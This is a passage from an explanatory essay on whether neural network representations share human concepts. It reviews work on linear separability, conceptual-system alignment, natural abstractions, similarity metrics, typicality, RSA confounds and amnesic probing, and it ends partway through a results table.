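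λx + (1 − λ)y is in C whenever x and y are in C and 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1

If two shades are green, for example, any shade between them should be green as well.

Convexity seems to explain what is wrong with grue. Let c be 1 for green emeralds and −1 for blue ones, and let e be 1 for emeralds examined before t and −1 for the rest. The last column is the product of c and e.

| Emerald | c | e | c × e |
|---|---|---|---|
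| Green, examined before t (grue) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, examined before t (not grue) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Green, not examined before t (not grue) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue, not examined before t (grue) | −1 | −1 | 1 |

On a plot with c and e as axes, the grue emeralds sit at opposite corners of a square, so a straight line can divide green from blue but not grue from not-grue. A network could just as well use c × e and e as its axes. The green emeralds then sit at opposite corners, and a straight line can divide grue from not-grue but not green from blue. Both pairs of axes represent the same facts, so whether a concept is convex or linearly separable depends on which pair the network uses.

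Trained classifiers also get convexity for free. An ordinary classifier gives an image the label with the highest score, and each score is a linear function of the last embedding. The images that receive label k therefore occupy the region where

wₖ · x + bₖ ≥ wⱼ · x + bⱼ for every other label j

Each inequality selects the points on one side of a flat boundary, so the region that satisfies all the inequalities is always convex, even in a network trained on random labels. Convex regions are therefore evidence of a human concept only if the axes are ones that people use, which the name-transfer test is meant to check.

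### A concept's place among the others

A concept's relations to other concepts may also help determine what it is. Quine's example is "momentum", a word with so many connections to the rest of physics that no single one seems essential. On this view, evidence of a shared concept would come from the whole pattern of similarities rather than from one boundary.

Roads and Love (2019) tested this idea in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*. They describe a concept's pattern of similarities to all the others as its signature. If pictures and words reflect the same world, "rabbit" should have a similar signature in both, so one could match the two systems without seeing any picture paired with its name.

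They made three embeddings with GloVe, an algorithm that places items close together if they tend to occur in the same contexts. One came from web text, one from the Open Images collection of photographs and one from AudioSet, a collection of sounds. A mapping π pairs each concept in one system with a concept in another. If A and B are the two tables of similarities, the score of a mapping is

score(π) = Spearman correlation of A(i, j) with B(π(i), π(j)), over all pairs i, j

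Two concepts have no signature, because each table contains only one similarity, which stays the same if we swap the concepts. Three concepts can be enough if there is no noise. Suppose the similarities in the picture system are 0.9 for cat and dog, 0.3 for dog and car, and 0.2 for cat and car, and those in the text system are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct mapping scores 1, and swapping "cat" and "dog" lowers the score to 0.5. With 300 concepts, we can compare 44,850 similarities.

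Roads and Love knew the correct mappings, so they could check whether more accurate mappings had higher scores. For each number of correct matches, they sampled up to 10,000 mappings. The Spearman correlation between a mapping's accuracy and its score was 0.99 for text and images, and 0.92 for each of the other two pairs of systems. For text and images, the correlation rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

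A wrong mapping can still score higher than the correct one. To measure how often this happens, Roads and Love define alignment strength, which is 1 if no wrong mapping does this and 0 if they all do. With 10 concepts, the strength for text and images was 0.50, about the expected value if the correct mapping were no better than a random one. Adding the audio system raised it to 0.61. With 59 concepts, it was 0.945 for text and images, and adding audio raised it only to 0.954.

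The choice of concepts also mattered. For the smallest sets, the concepts that children learn earliest had a mean strength of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for randomly chosen ones. The researchers suggest that children may learn some words early because together they form a system that is easy to align. Another possible explanation is that parents choose words that are easy to tell apart.

Signatures distinguish broad groups better than close neighbours. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as pear and apple, lowered the alignment score by 0.16% on average. Swapping two from different groups, such as pear and violin, lowered it by 1.31%, about eight times as much. A high score is therefore good evidence that two systems agree on how fruits differ from instruments, but weaker evidence that they agree on how pears differ from apples.

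Roads and Love point out that matching is impossible if every concept is equally similar to every other. This happens in neural collapse, where a classifier's classes are separated as strongly as possible and are all the same distance apart. The classes then have no signatures, so strong separation can remove the information that would show which concept is which.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Most of the analyses used annotated data rather than raw images, so people had already divided the photographs into objects and named them. The researchers also tested whether correct mappings score well, which is easier than finding the correct mapping among all possible mappings.

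Roads and Love present their method as an answer to Quine, but it answers only part of his argument. It can show whether "gavagai" corresponds to rabbits or foxes. But suppose one system represents rabbits, foxes and owls, and another represents stages in the lives of rabbits, foxes and owls. If a rabbit stage is as similar to a fox stage as a rabbit is to a fox, and the same holds for every other pair, their similarity tables will be identical, however many animals we add.

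### The case for natural groupings

People rarely consider seriously that someone they talk to might mean rabbit stages rather than whole rabbits. Quine notes that the linguist assumes the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for whole rabbits. Someone who treats separation as evidence of alignment can make the same assumption about neural networks, but needs a reason for it.

The best reason to think that learners that separate the same things share concepts is that things in the world may already fall into groups. There are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to divide 100 objects into two groups, so if a network and a person independently arrive at the same division, something other than chance almost certainly led them to it. If foxes have more in common with cats than with chairs, any capable learner may discover this, and learners that separate the same things have probably found the same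 concepts. The objections from Quine and Goodman would then matter much less, because learners would have little reason to form concepts like "grue" or "rabbit stage".

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, proposed an early version of this idea, that there may be one best way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data, which different learners would reach by different routes. A commenter, jacob_cannell, argued that this follows from the notion of an optimum, although the optimum may have many equivalent encodings. He also pointed out that the visual cortex and many vision networks both start by detecting similar simple patterns.

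Sotala replied that applying the argument to people requires two more assumptions: that the same organisation is best for both biological cells and digital computers, and that human brains evolved to use something close to it. He thought the first was probably not literally true. He found the second more plausible for combining sight and touch, which people do almost optimally, than for abstract mathematics, which is too recent for evolution to have optimised.

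In his next post, Sotala asked what happens when a learner gains a dimension that its old concepts lack. His example is the old legal idea that landowners control everything above their land. When the aeroplane was invented, this concept didn't settle how far up their control went. Two learners could agree on every boundary on the ground and still extend them upwards differently.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made a more specific proposal, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits it into three claims:

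- Abstractability: the information about a system that matters far away from it has many fewer dimensions than the system itself.
- Human compatibility: these short summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind will learn approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's standard example is a box of gas. It contains an enormous number of molecules, but their collisions soon make the details of their motion useless for prediction. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful.

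To make the idea precise, Wentworth and others define a natural latent, a summary Λ of a system with parts X₁ and X₂ that (approximately) meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

The bias of a coin is a simple example. Once we know the bias, the first thousand tosses give us no more information about the next thousand, and either thousand is enough to estimate the bias. "Fox" may be a rougher example, if an animal's head or tail is enough to identify the species and if, once we know the species, seeing one tells us little more about the other. When summaries meet both conditions, a theorem guarantees that learners with different models of the same data can translate them into each other's terms.

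The theorem doesn't show that the world is full of natural latents or that human concepts are among them. In an early simulation, Wentworth built random networks of variables and found that distant regions of 110 variables had only about 3 to 10 dimensions in common. This supports abstractability but provides little evidence about human compatibility, since people have no everyday concepts for parts of random networks.

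Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, after observing that the embeddings of different models become more alike as the models grow. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, quote their claim that networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". It rests partly on how often events occur together. For events a and b, their pointwise mutual information is

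PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If foxes and snow each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 4%, they occur together four times as often as they would by chance. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the log of that ratio, log 4, or about 1.4. Some common training methods push the dot products of embeddings towards PMI values. If photographs and sentences both recorded every event perfectly, their PMI tables would be identical, and the embeddings learned from them would differ only by a rotation.

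Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find a shared solution, and networks tend toward simple solutions.

There is also evidence from a brain study, reviewed by Ramidi and Scharp, in which Cichy and colleagues compared responses to 92 images of objects. Human brain activity correlated with activity in the visual cortex of macaques, which have no access to human text. The correlation is hard to attribute to language, though humans and macaques have similar visual systems.

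### Shared data and shared observers

The argument from natural groupings works better for some of AligNet's clusters than for others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008), a natural kind is a grouping that exists in nature regardless of what people do or care about. Animals are a plausible example. Food is whatever people eat, and furniture is what they make for their homes, so both categories depend heavily on human interests. A learner could still discover these two categories by observing a world that people have shaped, but it would be learning about human habits and interests.

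Shared training data is therefore a serious alternative explanation. Current models learn from photographs and text that people produced, usually about things that are large enough to see and that interest them. Models trained on this material may be converging on a human view of the world. This possibility undermines the claim that any intelligent learner would end up with the same concepts, but not the claim that these models share some of ours. It also suggests that agreement may be weaker for things people have rarely photographed or described.

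Ramidi and Scharp give a good example of structure that doesn't correspond to anything real. The English word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster", and the Portuguese word for dragon lies near the Portuguese words for those. Pictures of dragons show a similar pattern. Since dragons don't exist, the shared structure must come from what people write and draw.

Ramidi and Scharp also object to the assumption that every picture and sentence is a perfect record of an event. We can't reconstruct the exact photograph from its caption, and much writing doesn't record observations at all. They accept that embeddings from different sources share a structure, but reject the further claim that this structure represents the fundamental nature of reality, which they take Huh and colleagues to be claiming. A weaker reading, on which models only learn which things tend to occur together, is easier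 to defend.

The choice of summary can also depend on the observer. Energy and volume summarize a gas well for someone who can't follow individual molecules, but an observer who could follow them might want other summaries. A cook and a botanist may classify a tomato differently without either being wrong. Defenders of natural abstraction can reply that different needs select different concepts from the same set of natural concepts. If so, agreement between a model and people would depend on what they need to predict as well as on the world.

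### Similarity scores without a baseline

Evidence of convergence also depends on how researchers measure similarity. A popular measure for comparing networks is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two tables K and L of dot products, after shifting each embedding so that its average is zero:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums include each item's similarity to itself. In a space with many dimensions, these values are much larger than the others, so even unrelated tables look alike. For two independent random embeddings of N items in d dimensions, the expected score is about d / (d + N). With 1,000 items, this is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. The score could therefore rise just because newer models have longer embeddings. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the items in one table and comparing the original score with the scores after shuffling.

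The correlation that Roads and Love use leaves out each item's similarity to itself and averages about zero for unrelated embeddings. A score can be reliably above zero and still be very small. Ramidi and Scharp include a study by He and colleagues that compared language models with brain activity in people listening to stories. The average correlations were about 0.057 for one model and 0.086 for another. Noise in brain recordings may explain these low values, but the results alone can't show that the models and the brain share most of their structure.

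Two embeddings can also have something in common while each contains information that the other lacks. In another study that Ramidi and Scharp review, researchers aligned satellite images of neighbourhoods with a language model's descriptions of them, and the median cosine similarity was about 0.60. But the researchers could predict about 77% of the variation in poverty from the images and descriptions together, compared with about 63% from the images alone. The descriptions must have contained useful information that the prediction method did not get from the images.

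Tests with a known chance level are easier to interpret. In 2025, Schnaus and colleagues matched the internal geometry of vision and language models without any paired examples. Ramidi and Scharp report that the resulting classifier was right 51.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. Random similarity can't explain this result, but shared human data could.

Aho and colleagues tested a model of early word learning that had already learned some pairs of words and pictures. It had to match two new words to two new pictures by comparing their similarities to the learned concepts. Ramidi and Scharp give its accuracy as about 80% with 21 learned concepts and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. As in the experiments by Roads and Love, a larger system of concepts made new ones easier to match.

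## Do distances in the embedding match how people grade similarity?

Two embeddings can separate the same groups perfectly and still disagree about which things are alike. Suppose an embedding has one axis for being an animal and another for living or working in water, with a dog at (1, 0), a dolphin at (1, 2) and a submarine at (0, 2). The dolphin and the submarine are the closest pair, so the dog is the odd one out. Tripling the first axis moves the dog to (3, 0) and the dolphin to (3, 2) but leaves the submarine where it was. The dog and the dolphin are then the closest pair, and the submarine is the odd one out.

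| Pair | Original distance | Distance with the first axis tripled |
|---|---|---|
| dog, dolphin | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| dolphin, submarine | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| dog, submarine | 2.24 | 3.61 |

A vertical line divides the animals from the vehicle in both embeddings, so a probe would score 100% on each. Most people would probably choose the submarine, and only the second embedding matches that choice.

The same thing can happen with any invertible linear map, meaning one that can be undone. Suppose w · x + b is positive for every animal and negative for every vehicle, and a map A moves each point x to x′ = Ax. Then w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives

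w′ · x′ = w · x

so the new boundary sorts every item exactly as the old one did. Distances behave differently:

‖Ax − Ay‖² = (x − y)ᵀ AᵀA (x − y)

Applying an invertible linear map A to the embedding preserves all distances only if AᵀA is the identity matrix, which means that A is a rotation or a reflection. If AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, all distances grow or shrink by the same factor, so the odd one out stays the same. Any other invertible linear map keeps the same groups linearly separable but can change which pairs are closest.

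Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted AligNet's teacher model to human judgments with an affine map, and its accuracy on THINGS triplets rose by about 17 points. A learned square matrix of the kind they used is almost always invertible. If this one is, the map didn't change which groups were linearly separable, so a test of linear separability would not detect any of the improvement.

In practice, a probe's accuracy can be a little sensitive to stretching the space, because a probe trained on few examples, or with a penalty on large weights, relies more on directions in which the points vary a lot. But a probe's success is still only weak evidence that the distances are right.

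### Typical and untypical members

Distances within a category also matter, because people regard some members as better examples than others. If a robin and a penguin swap places in an embedding, birds still occupy the same set of points, so linear separability and the separation ratio don't change. An embedding could therefore have penguins at the centre of the bird region and robins at its edge, and no measure of how well birds separate from fish would show it.

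Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested language models on both categories and typicality. They digitised the ratings from three classic psychology studies, two by Eleanor Rosch (1973 and 1975) and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg (1978), which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. People rated an orange as a typical fruit, for example, and a squash as a less typical one. The researchers compared these ratings with embeddings from more than 40 models. Most were decoders such as Llama and Gemma, which generate text by predicting the next word. Others were encoders such as BERT, which learned to fill in missing words.

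To test whether the embeddings reflect human categories, they grouped each model's embeddings by k-means, with as many clusters as there were human categories. They then measured the overlap with adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. At each model's best layer, the AMI was about 0.55 on average. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Choosing the best layer by its agreement with people inflates the scores slightly, but all the models were clearly above chance.

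The figures for static embeddings, the vectors a model stores for words before processing any context, are less certain. Shani and colleagues give an average AMI of about 0.45, but their detailed table, which covers most of the models, has no value above 0.29. The table also has negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so two of the columns may be swapped.

For typicality, the researchers correlated people's ratings with the cosine between each item and its category name, such as "robin" and "bird". The table gives the Spearman correlations for the static embeddings of five models.

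| Model | Rosch 1973 (48 items) | Rosch 1975 (552 items) | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 (449 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

These correlations are weak. A model can group both robins and penguins with the birds even if its distances only weakly reflect which is the better example of a bird. Larger models did no better than small ones.

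Shani and colleagues also report that the layers that separate categories best correlate systematically less well with people's typicality ratings than static embeddings do. Their tables only partly support this. For some models the correlation falls sharply, for instance from 0.32 to 0.06 for the CLIP text encoder on the 1975 ratings. But of the 30 models with both results for those ratings, it fell for 15, rose for 13 and stayed the same for two. For most decoders, both correlations are too low for the difference to mean much.

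The description of the measure is also inconsistent. In the main text, the measure compares each item with the category's name, but in the table captions it compares each item with the centre of the model's cluster. The two comparisons can give different results because the word "bird", for example, occurs in sentences that have little to do with any particular bird.

### Are human categories inefficient?

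Shani and colleagues explain the poor match by arguing that language models compress meaning aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance. Their evidence is a score that combines the cost of a grouping with the spread inside its groups:

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the centre of their group)

I(X; C) is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. For N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on,

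I(X; C) = log₂N − (n₁ log₂n₁ + n₂ log₂n₂ + …) / N

Putting everything in one group takes 0 bits but leaves a large spread, while giving each item its own group leaves no spread but takes log₂N bits. A lower L means a better compromise between bits and spread. With β = 1, k-means clusters of the models' embeddings had lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested.

This comparison is biased towards the models because it measures the spread of the human categories in the model's embedding, and k-means is designed to minimize the spread of its groups in that same embedding. For example, we can add a car at (0, 0) to the dog, dolphin and submarine and compare two ways of dividing the four.

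| Grouping | Bits | L, original embedding | L, first axis tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water | 1 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Animals and vehicles | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In the original embedding, k-means would separate land from water, and the human categories would look inefficient. With the first axis tripled, k-means would separate animals from vehicles, and the same human categories would be the best available, even though nothing about the people has changed. A high L is therefore mostly a sign that the model's distances don't follow human categories, which was already clear from the AMI.

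A fairer test would measure human categories using distances that come from people, such as those in an embedding fitted to their similarity judgements. L also showed no clear relation to what models can do. Across 13 models, its correlation with scores on MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, was −0.20 and not statistically significant.

### Where in a language model to look

A weak correlation can mean that a model lacks the information or that the researcher looked in the wrong place. Static embeddings could easily be the wrong place. Llama's tokenizer splits the items in the typicality data into 2.19 pieces on average, so the embedding of many words is the mean of several fragments. Shani and colleagues found that tokenisation didn't correlate with their results. Still, it would be surprising if Word2Vec, a far simpler method, had learned more about which birds are typical than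 a model with 70 billion parameters.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, used a model's neurons instead of its embeddings to measure how similar words are. For each word, they generated 400 sentences containing it and sampled 1,000 about other words. They then tested how well each neuron's activity alone distinguished the two sets, and called the neurons that passed a threshold the word's "experts". The similarity of two words was the number of experts they shared divided by the number of neurons that were experts for either word. If "cat" and "dog" have 100 experts each and share 50, their similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

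They compared this measure with people's ratings of 1,000 word pairs. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model they tested (70 million parameters) and 0.79 for the largest (12 billion). The correlation between different people's ratings was 0.84. When they used embeddings from the models' last layer on the same word pairs, the correlation with people's ratings was at most 0.25.

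The gap is large, but each embedding came from a single word, while the experts came from hundreds of sentences. As Fedzechkina and colleagues note, a sentence about cats may also mention dogs, so some of the overlap between experts could reflect which words appear together in the generated sentences. Averaging each word's embeddings over the same sentences would have been a closer comparison.

They also found signs of a hierarchy. Of the neurons in the largest model that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42% were also experts for "animal", compared with less than 9% in either of two baselines. For furniture the figure was 70%. This is evidence that the broad category and its members share parts of the network, which distances between embeddings can't show. The results weaken the case for judging a language model by its word embeddings. But neither the hierarchy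 nor the word pairs test whether models grade typicality as people do, for example by treating robins as more typical birds than penguins.

Researchers can also ask a model to judge similarity instead of measuring distances between its internal vectors. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs*, asked 77 open models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used 128 objects from THINGS, fitted a 30-dimensional embedding to each model's answers and compared it with one fitted to people's answers. They chose this method partly because nobody knows which layers can be fairly compared across different models.

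The models that matched people best had usually been trained further to follow instructions, while the number of parameters made little difference. This training might have changed what the models represent, or only made them better at answering the question. Studdiford and colleagues also found that no existing benchmark fully accounted for the differences in alignment. An embedding fitted to a model's answers describes its behaviour, so it can match people's embedding even if distances inside the model don't.

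### Which dimensions produce the similarities

An overall match doesn't show what the similarities depend on. To find out, researchers look for a small set of dimensions that can reproduce the choices. The method behind the human THINGS embedding, called sparse positive similarity embedding (SPoSE), gives each object i a value xᵢₖ on each dimension k and computes similarity as a sum:

S(i, j) = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + … , with every xᵢₖ at least 0

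The embedding's values can't be negative, and a penalty pushes most of them towards zero. Similarities alone can't determine the axes, because dot products stay the same when the whole space rotates. The two restrictions favour axes on which an object either has a property to some degree or lacks it, and people can often name these properties. Because each similarity is a sum over dimensions, researchers can also calculate how much each dimension contributed to a choice.

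Du and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) applied this approach to language models and to models that also process images. They collected 4.7 million triplet judgements from the models and fitted 66 dimensions to 1,854 objects. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects formed clusters like those in human data. Du and colleagues concluded that the models' representations share basic features with people's but are not identical to them.

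That is better evidence than separated clusters, because it shows which properties the choices depend on. But the dimensions describe the models' answers, and a model could give human-like answers without organising its internal vectors in the same way, because text that people wrote contains many statements about which things are alike.

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner and colleagues) compared the internal vectors of an image classifier with human choices. The network relied mainly on visual properties, while people relied more on meaning. Some of their agreement therefore had different causes in the network than in people.

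For example, suppose people and a network each pick the odd one out of three objects, people by whether the objects are food and the network by whether they are yellow. Given a lemon, a banana and a brick, both pick the brick. Given a lemon, a strawberry and a tennis ball, people pick the tennis ball and the network picks the strawberry. A test with many triplets of the first kind and few of the second would give the network a high score.

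People also seem to use different properties for different categories, which a single distance can't do. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, studied this by pruning, which means removing features from an embedding. One way to adjust an embedding is to give each feature f a weight:

similarity(A, B) = w₁f₁(A)f₁(B) + w₂f₂(A)f₂(B) + …

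Pruning gives each feature a weight of 0 or 1, so it either removes the feature or leaves it unchanged. In earlier work from the same group, keeping only 20% of the features in one layer of an image classifier improved predictions of how similar people judge animals to be. The share of variation predicted rose from 61% to 75%, measured on data not used to choose the features.

Bavaresco and colleagues then pruned a model separately for animals, fruits, vegetables, vehicles and furniture. Because different features could carry the same information, they also compared the subspaces that the features span. These subspaces differed between categories, and even within a category, depending on whether the objects were very similar or only slightly similar.

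This suggests that vision models contain much of the information people use, but that no single distance measure weights it correctly for every category. Size might matter a lot when people compare animals but very little when they compare fruits. An embedding with one fixed set of weights could separate animals from fruits perfectly, but the weights would still be wrong for at least one of the two categories.

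### High correlations from a confound

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is a stronger test than separability, but two systems can produce similar tables of pairwise similarities while relying on different properties, if those properties are correlated in the test items.

Suppose eight photographs show four animals on grass and four pieces of furniture on wooden floors. People rate two photographs as similar if they show the same kind of thing, and a network's embedding places them close together if they have the same background. The two sets of similarity scores are identical across all pairs, so their correlation is 1. If two of the animals were instead on wooden floors and two pieces of furniture on grass, 12 of the 28 pairs would match in kind and 12 in background, but only four would match in both. The correlation would drop to −0.17, although neither the people nor the network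 had changed.

Dujmović and colleagues call the first of these problems a mimic effect and the second a modulation effect. They compared artificial networks with each other and with recordings from primate and human brains, and found that confounds in the images could produce high RSA scores between systems known to work differently. Scores also depended heavily on which images the researchers chose. A model's high correlation on one set of items may therefore not hold for others.

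Similar questions arise for abstract words, which have no photographs or backgrounds. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) studied 40 German nouns ranging from concrete to abstract. They divided all 9,880 possible triplets among 40 people, who picked the odd word out of each. A pair's similarity was the share of its 38 triplets in which people picked the third word.

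The correlation between people's table and the models' distances was 0.53 for word2vec, 0.51 for a similar method called fastText, 0.37 for the larger of two BERT models and 0.14 for GPT-2, an older language model. After controlling for word frequency, length and spelling, people's table also had a correlation of 0.53 with a table based only on how concrete they had rated each word. So the models may match people simply because both separate concrete words from abstract ones.

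To test this, Iaia and colleagues used a regression to predict each embedding from the word's concreteness, subtracted the prediction and repeated the comparison. The correlations with people's similarity judgments fell by 20.6% on average. Word2vec's fell by 26%, which would take it from 0.53 to about 0.39. Removing word frequency, length or spelling changed the correlations by less than 7.6%.

Another way to check this is with a partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two tables x and y would agree if neither were related to a third table z:

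r(x, y | z) = [r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)] / √[(1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)]

The correlation between word2vec and rated concreteness was 0.28. Putting this and the two values of 0.53 above into the formula gives roughly 0.47. Most of the agreement therefore remains under either method, as far as linear adjustments can show.

Something other than concreteness accounts for most of the correlation between people and language models in Iaia and colleagues' study, even if it is none of the properties they tested. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that people and models agree only on concreteness. Concreteness was also likely to matter more in this study than it would for an ordinary set of words, because the 40 words came from a group of nouns chosen to vary widely in concreteness.

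Concreteness is part of what words mean, so agreement on it is real agreement. It isn't a confound in the way that grass is. But the correlation doesn't show agreement on something narrower, such as how justice relates to mercy. To test that, a researcher would need to compare abstract words with each other, as the fine-grained triplets in Levels do for objects.

### Whose judgements count?

All these comparisons use people's similarity judgements as the standard, and most average those judgements over many people. The average is a good standard if individuals differ only by random error, but if they differ systematically, it may not match any one person's judgements.

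Colón and Rogers collected enough answers from each person to fit a separate embedding for every participant in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*. Between 39 and 47 people took part for each kind of image, and each answered 610 questions about which of two pictures was more like a third. The pictures were computer-generated and varied in five ways. The faces, for example, differed in age, race, gender, location (urban or rural) and time of day.

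The researchers rotated and scaled each person's embedding to match the others as closely as possible, then grouped people whose embeddings were most alike. They found three groups for faces, two for places and two for objects. They then tested how accurately a classifier could predict each property from a group's embedding, where guessing would score 50%.

| Property of the face | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
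|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| Gender | 100% | 50% | 94% |
| Age | 99% | 53% | 70% |
| Location | 54% | 91% | 35% |
| Time of day | 59% | 82% | 49% |

The first group organised the pictures by the person shown, while the second mostly ignored age and gender and focused on the setting. A vision model that compares faces by their background would look fairly well aligned with the second group but badly misaligned with the first.

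Colón and Rogers chose the number of groups by silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the nearest other group. The score is only defined for two or more groups, so this method could not have shown that everyone belongs to a single group. The evidence for distinct groups is much weaker for objects than for faces. In both object groups, the classifier told furniture from vehicles without error and was almost perfect at classifying size. Averaging across people may therefore be fairly safe for the broad categories in AligNet's plots, but much less safe for images of people.

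Averaging people's answers can also hide whether they were unsure or disagreed. For example, they might be asked to pick the odd one out from pictures of an older woman in a city, an older woman in the countryside and a young man in a city. Those who compare the people pictured choose the young man, and those who compare the settings choose the woman in the countryside. If the two groups are the same size, the pooled answers are split evenly, as they would be if everyone had been unsure and picked one of those two pictures at random.

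If people split evenly on a question that each of them found easy, a model trained to reproduce that split would be uncertain even though no individual was. This matters for AligNet because its soft labels are meant to capture human uncertainty. Its student models' uncertainty correlates with people's response times, which is some evidence that part of the disagreement reflects individual doubt, since people who disagree but are each sure of their answer have no reason to respond slowly.

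Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, proposes a way to measure how far people differ in what they mean by a word. Each person writes a short response to the word, such as the first few things it brings to mind, and a language model turns the response into a vector v of length 1. The distance between persons i and j is

δᵢⱼ = (1 − vᵢ · vⱼ) / 2

and the "sharedness" of the concept is 1 minus the average distance over all pairs of people. If three people are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 apart, the sharedness is 0.8.

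The same distances can show whether a language model is further from people, on average, than people are from each other. If people are 0.20 apart on average and the model is 0.35 from them, its answers are unusual. If the model is only 0.12 from them, it is closer to the middle of the group than most people are, which would make it a good match to the average but a poor imitation of any one person.

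This would be particularly useful for moral concepts, where a single correct answer is hard to defend. Durstewitz asks whether people agree more about words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel" and "brave", than about purely evaluative words, such as "good" and "right". If they do, an averaged embedding would be a much better standard for words like "cruel" than for words like "good".

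The method is partly circular, however, because it uses distances in a model's embedding to measure differences between people. If that embedding grades meanings differently from people, it could exaggerate some disagreements and miss others. The encoders are trained on similarity judgements, which reduces this problem but again relies on averages.

Culture raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Shani and colleagues translated their existing dataset into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, and found that the models matched human typicality poorly in every language. But they didn't collect new ratings from speakers of those languages, so a model that had correctly learned which fruits Spanish speakers find typical would have scored lower wherever those speakers differ from the people Rosch tested in the 1970s.

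Even one person's similarity judgements change with context, as in Born and colleagues' example of the horse and cart. An embedding with fixed distances can match judgements averaged over many people and contexts and still mispredict the judgement of a particular person with a particular comparison in mind.

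## Does the model use the separation, and does it extend it to new cases as people do?

Someone with the concept of an animal uses it to infer, for example, that a thing breathes, and applies it to animals they have never seen. A network could separate the same things as people and match their similarity judgments without using the separation in its later layers. It could also use the separation but extend it to unfamiliar cases in ways people would reject. Researchers test whether a network uses a separation by changing the embedding and measuring the effect on the output. They test how the network extends it by making inputs in which cues that previously occurred together point to different answers.

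### Readable but idle

Researchers train a probe after the network has been trained. A successful probe therefore shows that a property is present in the embedding, but not that anything later in the network depends on it.

Suppose a network gives a dog the embedding (3, 1) and a chair the embedding (−1, −3). A probe with weights w = (1, 1) scores them at 4 and −4, so it separates them perfectly. The network's next layer takes the dot product of the embedding with a vector v. If v = (1, 0), that layer outputs 3 for the dog and −1 for the chair. If v = (1, −1), it outputs 2 for both, and nothing after it can respond to the difference. The probe's scores are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the network uses the separation.

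An embedding can contain information that later layers don't use, either because an earlier layer used it or because it accompanies something useful. Control tasks detect memorisation by the probe, but they can't show whether the model uses a property that is in the embedding.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a more direct test, which is to remove the property and see whether the model gets worse at its task. It has five steps:

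1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, which gives a direction w.
2. Remove that direction from every embedding h, using h̃ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed embeddings and remove its direction too, until no probe does better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Pass the changed embeddings through the rest of the network and measure its performance.
5. Repeat the measurement after removing the same number of random directions.

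In the example above, step 2 moves both the dog and the chair to (1, −1). The layer with v = (1, 0) now outputs 1 for both, instead of 3 and −1. The layer with v = (1, −1) still outputs 2 for both, because it never used the difference between them.

Step 5 matters because any damage to an embedding can hurt performance. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues added the correct value of the property back to the embedding and retrained the last part of the network. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop.

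Before any removal, BERT, a language model whose embeddings have 768 numbers, predicted words correctly about 94% of the time. Its accuracy was high because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
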